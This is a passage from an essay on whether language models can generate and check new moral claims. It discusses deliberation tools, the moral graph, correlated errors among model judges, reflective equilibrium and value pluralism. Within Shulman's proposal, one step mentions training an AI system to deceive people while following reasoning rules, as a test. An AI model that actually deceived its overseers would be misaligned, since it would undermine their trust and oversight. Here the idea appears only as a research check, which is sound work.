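3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects the winning draft.
5. The members read the draft and criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to produce a revised statement in the same way.

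More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements took account of criticism from participants in the minority while reflecting the majority's position.

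These results are about agreement and, to a lesser degree, perceived quality. The system might produce a new moral claim by accident. For example, if one member wrote that anyone who pays tax should have a vote, and another wrote that many 16-year-olds pay tax, a draft could combine the two into an argument that neither had made. But the selection step makes surprising conclusions less likely, because it favours the draft that members seem most likely to approve. That draft will usually express what their views have in common.

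Later work has focused mostly on the system's political uses. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Tessler and others consider whether such tools could let large numbers of people deliberate on equal terms. That question is separate from whether the system's statements contain new ideas.

### The moral graph

The second system comes closer to Swanson's model. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute described it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to find out which values should guide a chatbot's answers to divisive questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

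A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should respond. It asks what they would pay attention to in such a situation and summarises the answer on a "values card". A language model then looks for pairs of cards where the second value might be a wiser version of the first, and writes a short story about someone who moved from the first to the second. Other participants read the story and say whether that person became wiser. If enough of them say yes, the system draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the moral graph, and the values that do best in these comparisons rank highest.

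Suppose one participant wants the chatbot to remind the girl what her church teaches, and another wants it to help her work out what her faith means to her. The model might suggest that the second value is wiser, because repeating a rule doesn't help someone who already knows it. The model has then linked the two participants' values with a comparison and a reason that neither of them gave.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top although the system gave them no special status.

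This trial, too, mainly tested agreement. Saying that a character in a story became wiser is a moral judgment, but the story may have influenced it. A useful check would be to have a language model write a story about moving in the opposite direction, which it could probably make equally appealing. The trial also compared participants' values only with each other, so a comparison that was new to all 500 of them may already be familiar in pastoral care or counselling.

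Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others extended the approach in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues that both AI systems and institutions need richer descriptions of what people value than preferences provide. The paper mainly proposes further research and reports no new moral claim produced by a moral graph.

### How philosophers have judged work by models

Very few researchers have asked philosophers whether a model's work is original. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* They interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025, and asked them to rate answers to philosophical questions without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

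The interviews showed that participants at first resisted the AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally doubted whether it was capable of philosophical thought at all. Meng and colleagues report that participants recognised the AI's skill at formal logic and at reproducing knowledge, but consistently found it weak in originality and in reasoning through opposing views.

This is a direct but weak test of perceived originality. The sample was tiny and included students, and the questions were about philosophy in general. The ratings measure only whether an answer seemed new to the raters, not whether the idea was already in print. Blind rating only partly guards against bias, since raters may recognise an AI's style and mark the answer down.

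In an older experiment, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asked it ten questions that Dennett also answered. Experts on Dennett's work then tried to tell his answer to each question from four by the model. They succeeded about half the time, compared with the one in five expected from guessing. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, notes that the experts did less well than expected. A convincing imitation of Dennett may contain nothing that Dennett had not already thought, so the experiment measures one kind of quality but not novelty.

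Models have also judged arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) compares models' ratings of philosophical arguments with those of one human rater, Emery Cooper. Newer and larger models usually came closer to Cooper's ratings than older and smaller ones from the same company. Better judges would be useful because a model can produce far more arguments than philosophers have time to read. But the comparison only measures agreement with one person, and a model that judges arguments well may still be bad at recognizing which ones are new.

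Evidence from science suggests that judging novelty is particularly hard to automate. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 ratings that scientists gave to research ideas to test automatic measures of novelty, including unusual combinations of words, distance in meaning from other texts, and ratings by language models. None matched the experts well. The language models did especially badly because they gave nearly every idea a similar middling score. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) proposes measuring an argument's originality by its rarity, separately from its quality. That distinction is right, but an argument that is rare in a set of essays may still have been published centuries ago.

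Philosophers who referee for journals have begun to see AI-written work. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one philosopher writes that such papers often contain an interesting idea that deserves a good paper. The same commenter estimates that about half of them argue that AI can't be a knower or give testimony, so the submissions seem to be repetitive. This is one person's impression, and someone still needs to check that an interesting idea is new and argue for it properly.

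### Whether any case meets the standard

There appears to be no documented case yet of a model giving good reasons for a moral claim that was absent from earlier writing. Claude's first impossibility proof, about uncertainty between moral theories, might qualify, but the person who had asked for it found it obvious. The arrows in the moral graph come with reasons and some human support, but nobody seems to have compared them with what ethicists had already written.

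The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that models cannot produce one, because hardly anyone has looked. To confirm one, someone would have to take a promising claim, search the literature for it using several vocabularies, and publish the result, as mathematicians now do for the Erdős problems. Most of the studies above also used models weaker than current ones.

Journals' rules may hide some cases. Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* reports that Douglas Portmore, who edits *Ethics*, thinks an AI tool cannot be an author or co-author because it can't take responsibility for its work. This rule is sensible, but it lets a model's idea enter the journal only under a person's name, and readers may not learn where the idea came from. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) gives another reason to exclude AI-written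 work, which is that readers rely on a person's effort and judgment as evidence that a text deserves their attention. Other editors are more open to such work. Brian Earp is preparing a special issue of *JME Practical Bioethics* that will debate when, if ever, a journal should publish largely AI-generated work.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* may provide better evidence. It invites essays produced mainly by AI on any philosophical topic, and a committee including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. Entries close on 31 October 2026, with results due at the end of January. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay, which should help to show whether the main idea came from the model or from the person prompting it.

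## Checking a moral claim when no experiment is available

The judges of the AI Philosophy Competition can decide which essays argue well, but they have no test that would show whether an essay's moral conclusion is true. A moral claim can be well argued and popular but still false, and no experiment will reveal the error. Swanson's readers could test his claim about fish oil and Raynaud's. If fish oil did nothing for people with the condition, a large enough trial would have shown it, however good his reasoning looked.

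Experiments and surveys can still test the factual premises of a moral argument. Suppose a language model combines two texts. An ethicist has written that it is wrong to profit from someone's mistake if you know about it and could easily point it out. An economist has reported that many firms can see which customers have forgotten a subscription and keep charging them. The model concludes that these firms are acting wrongly. Researchers could survey these customers and might find that most had not forgotten but were keeping the subscription in case they wanted it later. But no survey would show whether the ethicist's principle is right. People might learn something about it by living by it for a while, though they would still have to judge whether the results were good.

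### What mathematics has that ethics lacks

A subject can have reliable checks without experiments, as mathematics does. Nobody could find out by observation that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but Euclid proved it in a few lines. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. Anyone who doubts the proof can go through its steps, and competent readers will agree about whether they are correct.

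Proof matters because checking examples can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for any whole number N from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to N have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). The smallest N for which this is false is 906,150,257. A moral principle that gives the right answer in every case anyone has considered may also fail in a case no one has considered, and philosophers have considered far fewer than 906 million cases.

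Ethics has some proofs, such as Harsanyi's, but they only show what follows from their assumptions. Mathematical proofs also start from unproved axioms. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because mathematicians can study geometry both with and without Euclid's parallel axiom, but a manager deciding whether to refund a thousand forgotten subscriptions has to act on one set of moral premises or another. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, we have little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgment. The checks available in ethics are mostly ways of making that judgment more careful.

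### Why weak checks matter

Every check produces some errors, and how much they matter depends on what share of the claims are bad to begin with. A join is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a model produces 10,000 moral joins, of which 1 per cent, or 100, are sound, and a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound joins and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. She then accepts 90 sound joins and 495 unsound ones, so only about 15 per cent of the joins she accepts are sound. If she instead accepts 40 per cent of the unsound joins, the figure falls to about 2 per cent, only slightly better than the 1 per cent she would get by picking joins at random.

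In general, if a share p of the joins is sound, and the reviewer accepts a share t of the sound ones and a share f of the unsound ones, the sound share of what she accepts is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

A second reviewer who sees only the joins that the first accepted can help a great deal or not at all.

| Reviewers | Unsound joins each accepts | Sound joins accepted | Unsound joins accepted | Share of accepted joins that are sound |
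|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One | 40% | 90 | 3,960 | 2% |
| Two, whose mistakes are unrelated | 5% | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two, who always agree | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Swanson had less need to worry about this, because he and Smalheiser reported only seven cases in ten years and studied each one closely. A model can produce thousands of joins in a day, and nobody will have chosen them as carefully.

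Scientists have reduced their error rates by making their checks stricter. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate. Studies replicate much more often when a journal agrees to publish them based on their plan, before anyone knows the results. Some fields used to accept a result that chance alone would produce one time in 20, and now require a result that chance would produce one time in 20 million. One in 20 is the 5 per cent in the example above. At one in 20 million, the reviewer would almost never accept an unsound join.

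Ethicists can't tighten their standards in this way because they don't know their error rates. To measure those rates, they would need a large set of moral claims that they already knew to be sound or unsound.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method for testing moral principles is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when calm, informed and not obviously biased, and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she gives up whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that considered judgments can concern particular situations, broad standards or very abstract requirements, so the method does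 not always go from cases to principles.

The principle about mistakes explains why a shopkeeper should not keep a £50 note that a customer mistook for a £5 note. But it also implies that a chess player does wrong when she takes a piece her opponent left undefended by mistake, which hardly anyone believes. We could limit the principle to people who have not agreed to compete. It would then fit both cases and still apply to the subscription firms.

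In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers background theories, such as those about psychology or how societies work. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) says that the evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the moral views they help to assess. Without that rule, someone could defend her view of punishment with a theory of human nature that she believes only because it supports that view.

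According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have defended the method as an account of when a belief is justified, not of when it is true. A slave owner who removed every inconsistency from his opinions might have ended up with a more consistent defence of slavery. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same worry about AI systems in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Careful reflection might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, in which case a system that started with the wrong beliefs would stay wrong.

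Making moral verdicts coherent can make them more or less accurate, depending on how reliable they were to begin with. Suppose five cases are alike in every way that matters, so they must all get the same verdict, and someone whose verdicts differ adopts the majority verdict for all five. If each of her first verdicts had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority verdict has a 94 per cent chance. If each had only a 40 per cent chance, the majority verdict has a 32 per cent chance.

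*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) applies a formal version of reflective equilibrium to language models and links it to greater accuracy and truthfulness. The calculation would predict this result for subjects on which models are already mostly right. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they know the answers, so the result does not show that the method makes moral beliefs more accurate.

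Models could still do much of the checking. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that they could compare principles, generate counterexamples and find judgments that conflict. It also warns that they may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or settle on abstractions that leave open whose interests must give way. For example, a model might report that everyone thinks firms should treat their customers fairly, which is probably true but doesn't settle whether a manager should give a customer a refund.

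### Judgments about fresh cases

A principle adjusted to fit twenty cases will fit them, so a better test is to try it on new ones. Suppose an insurer learns that a customer has died and that her family doesn't know she had a policy. The revised principle implies that the insurer should tell them, and most people would agree. Now suppose a charity receives a monthly gift from a donor who has plainly forgotten about it. The principle applies to the charity just as it does to the subscription firm, but many people will hesitate to accept that.

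Their hesitation may show that the principle is too broad, or only that people are too lenient towards charities. In a medical trial, a patient's fingers warm up or don't, whatever her doctors hope. The main difference in a test of moral cases is that the only result is somebody's verdict, which may be biased. Researchers could reduce some kinds of bias by writing down in advance what the principle implies about each case, and then collecting verdicts from people who have never heard of it. This would stop them from choosing only convenient cases, but it would not remove a prejudice shared by everyone they asked.

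### Expert assessment

In *How moral philosophers can help society* (*Synthese*, 2025), Mintz-Woo distinguishes between strong and weak moral experts. A strong expert knows which moral position is correct and can draw true conclusions from it. A weak expert knows several positions that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are weak experts. Even if one group held true moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify it. A patient can compare surgeons by their patients' survival rates, but moral advisers have no comparable record.

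Weak experts can recognise old arguments and catch bad inferences, but most of the joins they accept may still be unsound. Suppose half of the 9,900 unsound joins contain a faulty inference and the other half have only a false premise. An expert who caught every faulty inference and never rejected a sound join would still accept 4,950 unsound joins along with the 100 sound ones, so only about 2 per cent of the joins she accepted would be sound.

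To do better, she would have to judge the premises, and her training may help less with that. Mintz-Woo acknowledges that philosophers can be biased even in their own specialties. In one experiment he cites, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas depended partly on the order in which they read them.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers could grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning until the systems became somewhat better philosophers than their graders. Those systems could then grade the next generation, and so on. But if the philosophers reward a mistake, later graders may learn to reward it too. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the best utilitarian, in which case rewarding skill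 would not lead to a single answer.

### Agreement between independent reasoners

When several people working separately reach the same answer, their agreement is often good evidence that they are right. Suppose three reviewers check 10,000 joins, of which 100 are sound. Each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the sound joins and 5 per cent of the unsound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will accept about 73 of the sound joins and only one or two of the unsound ones, so about 98 per cent of the joins they all accept will be sound. Bentham's Bulldog accordingly suggests training several different AI systems and trusting them on the questions where they agree.

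The calculation fails if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge which of two answers is better. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The main test used ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt. Their average correlation was 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

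Three companies built those models, so using different suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlations between more accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Overlapping training text is an obvious possible cause, but Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Their test also had reference answers, which moral theory lacks, so it can't show how closely models' moral errors are related. But if models share a moral mistake because most of their training text contains it, their agreement will look just like agreement on the truth.

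A test on legal questions suggests that a majority vote among models can also miss correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so voting rejected many correct answers that only a few models had given. This would be especially serious in a search for moral insight, because a new moral claim will usually start as a minority view.

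A more varied group of judges helps. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. For moral questions, developers could train models on separate bodies of text, such as one on Chinese writing and another on Arabic, although each model would probably be less capable. Even then, the models could agree and be wrong, since traditions that developed largely apart have agreed that husbands should rule their wives.

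Persistent moral disagreement does not prove that there are no moral truths. Some philosophers argue that it persists because there are none, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other possible explanations. The two sides may disagree about God or economics, they may have a personal stake in the answer, or moral facts may be as complicated as the hardest scientific ones.

### Shulman's proposal

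Shulman suggests choosing a method of reasoning by its success on questions people can check, and only then using it for moral questions. As he described it to 80,000 Hours, the plan goes roughly like this:

1. Write rules for good reasoning in plain language. One might tell an AI system to consider whether it would accept the same argument if the political sides were reversed.
2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules on questions with knowable answers, and compare how well they do.
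3. Choose a successful set that is as small and simple as possible, because a huge set could simply contain the answers.
4. Train an AI system to deceive people while following the rules, to see whether it can get away with it.
5. Apply the rules to harder questions, including philosophical ones.

He would also test the rules on questions that were once very hard, for example by asking whether a system with only the knowledge of 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. This would show how well the rules work when there is little evidence.

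The proposal's main advantage is that it measures error rates. It could also correct the factual and logical mistakes in many moral arguments. In Shulman's example, people once argued that women should be barred from certain professions because women did not want to enter them. If that were true, a ban would have been pointless.

The main objection is that rules that work for checkable questions may not work for moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog calls the plan of relying on such rules arguably the most promising one for AI philosophy, but accepts that it could fail for this reason. In physics, for example, preferring the simplest theory that fits the data often works. In ethics, the same rule would favour a theory with one basic value over value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values with no common measure. But nobody knows whether morality is simple. Two sets of rules could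 also do equally well on every checkable question and still disagree about the charity, because one gives more weight to principles and the other to verdicts on cases.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. If that is right, a method's success in subjects where it is already established is limited evidence that it will work in philosophy.

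In comments on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published Bentham's Bulldog's essay, one reader suggests adjusting for known differences between checkable and philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the tests could include philosophical cases where we are confident of the answer. The reader would also ask whether the rules seem plausible in themselves. These additions are sensible, but they bring back human moral judgment, which the plan was meant to check. Shulman's method might remove many bad reasoners, but it probably can't choose between two good ones who start from different values.

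### When a valid argument has an unwelcome conclusion

Suppose everyone agrees that the principle about mistakes implies that the charity should remind its forgetful donor. One reader accepts the principle and concludes that the charity should remind him. Another is sure that the charity may keep quiet, and concludes that the principle is false. Both responses are logically consistent. A reader would be inconsistent only if they accepted all the premises of a valid argument but rejected its conclusion.

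The same point applies to degrees of belief, since doubt about a conclusion should not exceed the combined doubts about its premises. Someone who was nearly sure of two premises may find that she is only 10 per cent sure of what follows from them. She could become more confident in the conclusion. If she stays at 10 per cent, her doubts about the two premises must add up to at least 90 per cent, but she can't work out from logic alone which premise to doubt.

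Astronomers had a similar choice when Uranus did not follow the path they had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, some astronomers again looked for an unknown planet, but there was none, and the error was in Newton's theory. Observation eventually showed which premise to give up in each case, but in ethics there is no comparable observation to settle the choice.

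Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers can still help by working out what each theory implies, so that members of the public can compare "baskets of theories and implications" and decide which to accept. An argument may persuade one person of its conclusion, while another finds the conclusion absurd and takes the argument as a reductio, which shows that a premise is false. Both learn more about what accepting the premises would commit them to.

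An unattractive implication is a weak objection to a theory if all its rivals share it. Someone who examined only one theory would not notice this, and might reject the theory too quickly.

This is a more modest aim than finding moral truths. Like looking for proofs, it suits language models because people can check the inference without trusting the model's moral judgment. But the manager still has to decide what to do, and deciding how much an unwelcome implication counts against a theory is itself a moral judgment.

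### AI as a source of moral hypotheses

The philosopher David Enoch has suggested that AI could propose moral hypotheses for people to judge. Philosophers of science have long drawn a similar distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake seizing its own tail. Other chemists didn't have to trust the dream, because they could test the structure. Likewise, if people can recognise a good moral claim, the model that proposed it doesn't need to be reliable. If they can't, most of the hypotheses they accept may be wrong, as in the base-rate example.

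Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, gives reasons to think people are better at checking moral claims than sceptics suppose. He argues that if there are moral truths, there is no special obstacle to knowing them. A sceptic may say that we don't know slavery is wrong, because we would have thought it acceptable if we had grown up in a society that did. Williamson answers that we would also have thought the earth was flat if we had grown up among people who were sure of it, yet we do know it is round.

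He thinks people often recognise that an act was wrong much as they recognise that it was deliberate, without deducing it from a general rule. They can then test general principles against real and imagined cases, and use the principles they adopt to correct biases in their judgment. He also thinks moral disagreement is less unusual than people assume, since arguments about evolution are no more likely to end than arguments about abortion.

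The comparison with the earth's shape is imperfect. Someone from a flat-earth society could measure shadows in two distant cities, or sail around the world, and the results would not depend on what his teachers had told him. It is harder to say what someone from a slave-owning society could do that would be as independent of his upbringing, though listening to the slaves is one possibility.

Williamson's argument also supports only part of what Enoch's suggestion needs. He says that moral knowledge requires only local reliability, and that we should not be surprised if people judge acts in their own society better than acts in societies they know less well. A moral claim that is new to everyone may be about situations nobody knows well. A model could make such a claim easier to judge by comparing those situations with familiar ones. Most people will have a clearer view of the shopkeeper with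 the £50 note than of a firm's billing policy, but they will still have to decide whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

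## Whether moral truths connect closely enough to infer one from others

Comparing a firm's billing policy with a shopkeeper's £50 note helps only if the truth about one bears on the truth about the other. Swanson could assume such connections, because articles on fish oil and articles on Raynaud's both describe the human body. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that moral truths may be much less connected, and that language models will therefore be less able to go beyond their training text in ethics than in a subject like geography.

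### The web of truth

Queloz starts from a remark that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in a 2024 interview. When asked how a model could learn about the world from text full of gaps and mistakes, Amodei replied that there is a "relatively simple web of truth" in which all true things are connected, while lies don't fit.

Inferring one moral truth from others works only if truth is systematic, which for Queloz means consistent and coherent. Truths are consistent if they don't contradict each other. They are coherent if they also support each other, so that we can infer some from others. "Honey is sweet" and "Oslo is in Norway" are consistent, but neither is a reason to believe the other. "New York is east of San Francisco" and "San Francisco is west of New York" are also coherent, because we can infer the second from the first.

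Queloz borrows an example of coherence from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid has three rows and three columns, with an x in the left-hand square of the middle row. Seven things are true of it:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. The x is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

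If someone deletes statement 5, we can recover it. Statements 2 and 3 put the x in the middle row, and statement 7 rules out the right-hand square of that row, so the x is not in the third column. We can recover any of the other statements about the x's position in a similar way.

Coherence also helps expose mistakes. If someone changed statement 5 to "The x is in the third column", the list would contradict itself. But we would not know which statement was wrong, because dropping either statement 5 or statement 7 would remove the contradiction. Queloz suggests that especially reliable sources could settle such cases.

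Errors can also spread through a web of beliefs, as the medieval philosopher Walter Burley noticed. "Paris is west of Prague" implies that either Paris is west of Prague or Keats did not die in Rome. A reader who later decided that Paris is not west of Prague could then infer that Keats did not die in Rome. She ought to give up the "either/or" sentence instead, as with Prior's sentence about tea. A model that had stored that sentence as a separate fact might keep it.

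Queloz thought the models of early 2025 probably made little use of these connections, because their training rewarded predicting the next word and pleasing human raters. But his main argument is about how much the connections could help any model, however well trained.

### What value pluralists claim

Queloz's doubts about ethics come from value pluralism, whose best-known defenders include Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. He divides the view into four claims:

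1. There are several distinct values, which are not all forms of one basic value such as happiness.
2. Some of these values conflict by their nature, so nobody could fully realise all of them even with unlimited time and money. His examples include truthfulness and kindness, liberty and equality, and justice and mercy.
3. Many values are incommensurable. They have no common unit, and no general rule, such as "justice always comes first", settles the conflicts between them.
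4. Truths about values therefore need not fit together into a system.

The third claim doesn't imply that choices between values are arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, but people can still have reasons for choosing one. Suppose someone finds that neither a career in philosophy nor one in consulting would be better for her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year would make consulting better, but she may well think it still wouldn't be. So we can't infer that two careers are equally good because neither is better, the way we can infer that two objects weigh the same because neither is heavier.

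A moral version of Rescher's grid shows what a model would be unable to infer. A friend asks what you think of his dull novel. Honesty is a reason to tell him, and kindness is a reason not to. If it is also true that you should tell him, but someone has deleted this from the record, we can't recover it from the other two statements. Somebody has to judge which consideration matters more in this case, and if pluralists are right, no formula can replace that judgment.

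Queloz goes too far when he calls such truths inconsistent. Honesty can count in favour of telling your friend the truth and kindness can count against it without contradiction, just as a flat can be convenient and expensive. Pluralism mainly casts doubt on the step from reasons like these to a verdict. That is still a serious problem, because people seeking moral insight from a model will often ask what someone should do.

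### Conflicts that are not mistakes

Queloz argues that moral conflicts can differ from factual ones. If one timetable lists the last train at ten and another at eleven, at least one is wrong, and a sensible traveller will trust neither until she has checked. But suppose a nurse has promised her son to come to his school play, and then a colleague falls ill and nobody else can look after the ward. She ought to go and she ought to stay, and noticing the conflict gives her no reason to doubt either obligation. If she stays, she will probably regret missing the play, apologise to her son and try to make it up to him. Queloz, following Williams, takes such regret as a sign that the promise still had a real claim on her.

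Williams saw that this view creates a logical problem. If the nurse ought to go and ought to stay, it seems to follow that she ought to do both. But she can't, and many philosophers think a person ought to do something only if they can. Williams avoided the contradiction by denying that when someone ought to do each of two things, it always follows that they ought to do both. If he was right, even one of the simplest ways of combining moral claims can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

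Another of Williams's examples suggests that regret is only weak evidence of real conflict. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible and may want to make amends, even though he broke no obligation. The nurse might likewise feel bad about her son's disappointment without having wronged him.

If some moral conflicts are real, making a model's moral beliefs consistent will sometimes remove a true one. Queloz makes this criticism of a system that extracts norms from a language model and filters them for consistency. But other conflicts reveal mistakes. Americans who said that everyone has a right to liberty and that some people may own others had to give up the second claim. It would have been absurd to treat the two claims as a tragic choice between values. We can't work out from pluralism alone which conflicts are real, so a pluralist model would still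 need some way to distinguish a dilemma from an error.

### Whether ethics has a hidden order

David Wiggins and Bernard Williams gave a more general reason for doubt in a 1978 essay on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Physicists and chemists can hope to find a few principles that explain many observations because a world too small to see underlies what they observe. Moral philosophers study human concerns, many of which conflict, and Wiggins and Williams wrote that this is "not a subject after all where very much is hidden". A simple scientific theory that fits the data may describe something real that underlies the data, but they thought there was nothing similar for a moral theory to describe.

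Queloz adds a historical argument. People have inherited their values from many traditions, which mixed by accident over centuries. It would be surprising if this had produced a neat system, so anyone who thinks it did should explain how.

Both arguments weaken the comparison with fish oil. Blood viscosity affected patients' fingers before anyone thought of connecting the two literatures, and it is hard to name anything in ethics that had similar effects before anyone noticed it. But a subject can contain undiscovered claims without a hidden layer of reality, as Euclid's geometry did. Wiggins and Williams also allowed that things can be hidden in a psychological or interpretive sense. Warren and Brandeis's argument about privacy could be an example, since they claimed that judges had already been protecting it under other names.

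The historical argument is weaker where people have deliberately made their judgments fit together. Judges try to treat similar cases alike, and lawyers complain when judges don't, so case law should have more order than chance would produce. Some of it will be consistently unjust, as the law of slavery was, but a model could still use that order to infer how a court would decide.

### Reasons that change sides

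Even when values do not conflict, a moral inference can fail because a feature that counts in favour of one act can count against another, or count for nothing. Jonathan Dancy defends this view of reasons, which he calls holism, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it to him. But if you discover that he stole it from a library, you may have no reason to return it to him at all.

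Consider an argument made from two texts:

1. It counts in favour of an event that it gives people pleasure.
2. Public hangings in eighteenth-century London gave large crowds pleasure.
3. Therefore something counted in favour of public hangings.

Many people would say that the crowd's pleasure made the hangings worse. The first premise is true of concerts and picnics, but a holist will deny that it is true of every event. Replacing each term with its definition would not reveal the fault, because the linking term, "pleasure", means the same in both premises.

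An opponent of holism can answer that the first premise was badly stated, because only innocent pleasure counts in an event's favour. The corrected principle applies everywhere and blocks the argument about hangings. Dancy would doubt that we can list all such conditions in advance. He also distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. My promise may be my reason for helping you move house, while the fact that nobody forced me to promise is only a condition that allows the promise to be a reason.

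Some philosophers, including Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, accept holism but still think there are moral principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts for or against an act. If so, someone combining moral claims can still reason from principles but has to check those conditions in each new case. Medicine has similar exceptions, since a drug that helps most patients can harm some. Doctors can often discover these exceptions by recording what happens to patients, but no measurement of a crowd's pleasure at a hanging would show whether that pleasure counts for or against the hanging.

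### Long chains of comparisons

Another common way to connect truths is to chain comparisons. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Philosophers call relations that always work this way transitive. Most people assume that "better than" is transitive too. If so, a model could combine one text's claim that A is better than B with another text's claim that B is better than C, and infer that A is better than C.

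In the 1990s Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin challenged this assumption with what are now called spectrum arguments. In one example, people can live for any length of time, and their lives are equally good apart from one period of pain, whose intensity is scored from 0 to 100. The first life contains a year of agony at 100. In each later life, the pain is 10 per cent less intense than in the one before but lasts three times as long.

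| Steps from the first life | Intensity of the pain | Years it lasts | Intensity × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 3 | 270 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 35 | 59,049 | About 2 million |
| 44 | 1 | About 10²¹ | About 10²¹ |

Each life in the series seems better than the next. Nearly everyone would choose a year of agony over three years of pain that is almost as bad, and the same seems true of every later step. If "better than" is transitive, the first life is better than the last. But the last life contains nothing worse than a barely noticeable itch that lasts far longer than the universe has existed, and most people would much rather have that itch than the year of agony.

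A utilitarian who measures suffering by multiplying intensity by time can accept the conclusion, and add that nobody can imagine 10²¹ years. Other philosophers keep transitivity and say that one of the steps must be false, though it is hard to say which. Rachels concluded that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin is more cautious but takes that possibility seriously. He suggests that different considerations may matter in different comparisons. The pains in neighbouring lives are so similar that duration determines which life is better, but when the first life is compared with the last, the difference between agony and an itch may matter more than any length of time.

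If transitivity fails in this way, combining two true published comparisons can lead to a false conclusion, even when "better" means the same in both. In medicine, too, A can influence B and B can influence C without A influencing C, but there a trial can test directly whether A influences C.

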